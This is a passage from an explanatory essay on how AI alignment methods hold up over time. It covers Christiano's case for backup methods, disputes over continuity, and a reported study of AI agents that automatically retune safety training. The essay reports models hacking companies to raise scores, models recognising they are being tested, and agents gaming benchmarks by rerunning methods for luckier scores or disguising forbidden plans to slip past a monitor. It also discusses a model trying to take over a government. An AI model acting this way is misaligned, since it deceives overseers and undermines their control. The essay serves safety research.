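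Christiano wants a backup mainly because existing methods could all fail together. If three methods each have a 30% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. If they share a single cause of failure, it is 30%. He suggests that very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards regardless of its details, in which case adjusting those details would not help. Humans might also become unable to recognize malicious behavior, which would defeat most kinds of monitoring. Developers could still detect misalignment for a while, but they might have no good response to it.

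A commenter objected that it makes no sense to ask whether current methods will "scale to superintelligence" when they already fail to align current models. Christiano answered with his definition of breaking down. The commenter still saw no technique in use that had a chance of scaling further, and added that developers had supervised their models so poorly that they failed to notice for weeks that the models were hacking other companies. Christiano said he counts adjusting the training environments, training on documents about the intended behavior and running monitors on live traffic as existing techniques. The commenter replied that aligning superintelligence by adjusting training environments was not impossible, but that the case for it was very weak.

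Much of this disagreement is about what alignment methods have to achieve. Recent incidents have already refuted any strong claim that these methods make models do what people intend, but the methods have so far met the weaker standard of letting people use AI without losing control. Neither standard is unreasonable, but anyone forecasting how the methods will age has to state which one they are using.

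Researchers also disagree about how different future systems will be from current ones. Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities improve across many areas and its alignment fails to keep up. He thinks this would probably break many of its existing alignment properties. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts that a safety approach that shows no sign of working today will work later. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a similar reason for skepticism about ARC's theory, which is that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment.

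Christiano agrees with Barak about continuity, and expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the last ten years. But he draws a different conclusion, because he thinks methods can break down without a change of paradigm. In his view, a model that hacks a company to get a higher score and a model that tries to take over a government differ mainly in how capable they are. Continuity makes tuned methods less likely to become inapplicable, but a model could still become capable enough to get around them.

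### Automated retuning

When a tuned method fails, developers can replace it by tuning again, and AI may make this much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this idea on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, and a search lasted up to 48 hours.

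A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced improvement. For example, with two benchmarks, 40% on both gives a mean of 40%, while 80% on one and 5% on the other gives 20%. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

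For all ten problems, the agents found methods that also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running the AI model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

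The comparison with people is not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The unseen benchmark is useful for checking whether the agents' best result was overstated in this way.

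The methods also reduced the ability to follow instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one had only about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. One of the main worries about such audits is that the model may recognize that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues addressed this, as far as they could measure it, by rejecting any training data that made such recognition more likely.

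If results like these hold up, the durability of a single tuned method will matter less. A method that lasts three months is good enough if developers can find its replacement in a weekend. The benchmarks and audits that guide the search still have to last. Chen and colleagues found that optimizing a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized, and that an agent cannot work on a failure that no benchmark measures. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

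Automated agents can also game the measurements. A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it had disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

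AI may also speed up theory. ARC is hiring someone to automate its technical work, and a well-defined mathematical problem gives an AI system a clear target. But Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, so people may need to develop the basic ideas in advance. For now, automation seems to help tuned methods more, because benchmarks for many common failures already exist.

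Fast research also does not guarantee that people will replace flawed methods quickly. Barak mentions MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020.

### Predictions for each form of ageing

Refutation will damage tuned methods most. Near-perfect safety figures that only a method's own developers have checked will usually turn out to be too optimistic. If independent teams design attacks for the next twenty methods with such figures, more than half should lose most of their claimed protection. Theorems will rarely turn out to be false, and those that do will usually be repairable, as happened with debate. Mistakes will be more common in the software that applies a theorem and in informal claims that go beyond it. A tuned method should do much better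 than other tuned methods if its claim is modest and outsiders have tried hard to break it. If most of the near-perfect figures survive attacks by independent teams, image defenses were a poor guide to alignment.

The more a method assumes about the inside of a model, the more likely it should be to become inapplicable when architectures change. Smoothing moved to transformers easily, while bound propagation mostly did not. By the same reasoning, developers should be able to keep using CaMeL, erase-and-check and debate on new architectures, while compact proofs will need new mathematics each time. Tuned methods that need only a score should transfer best, and automated retuning will make this easier. If developers could not restore good benchmark results on a new architecture by retuning, that would count against this prediction. ARC's plan is harder to place, because it depends on the inside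 of the model but would use training to find new explanations as models change. Christiano says the group is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

Both kinds of method can be irrelevant, but this is easier to see in theory-backed ones. A theorem's conditions are written down, so a careful reader can tell from the start that a rule about private files doesn't cover bad medical advice. A benchmark's growing irrelevance is harder to notice. Models change while the questions stay the same, and a model that recognizes the test may score better every year without becoming safer. Serious incidents over the next few years should therefore mostly involve behavior that no theorem covered and that benchmarks either missed or made look rare. This prediction is wrong if investigators keep finding that a theorem had ruled the behavior out or that standard tests had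 already shown it to be common.
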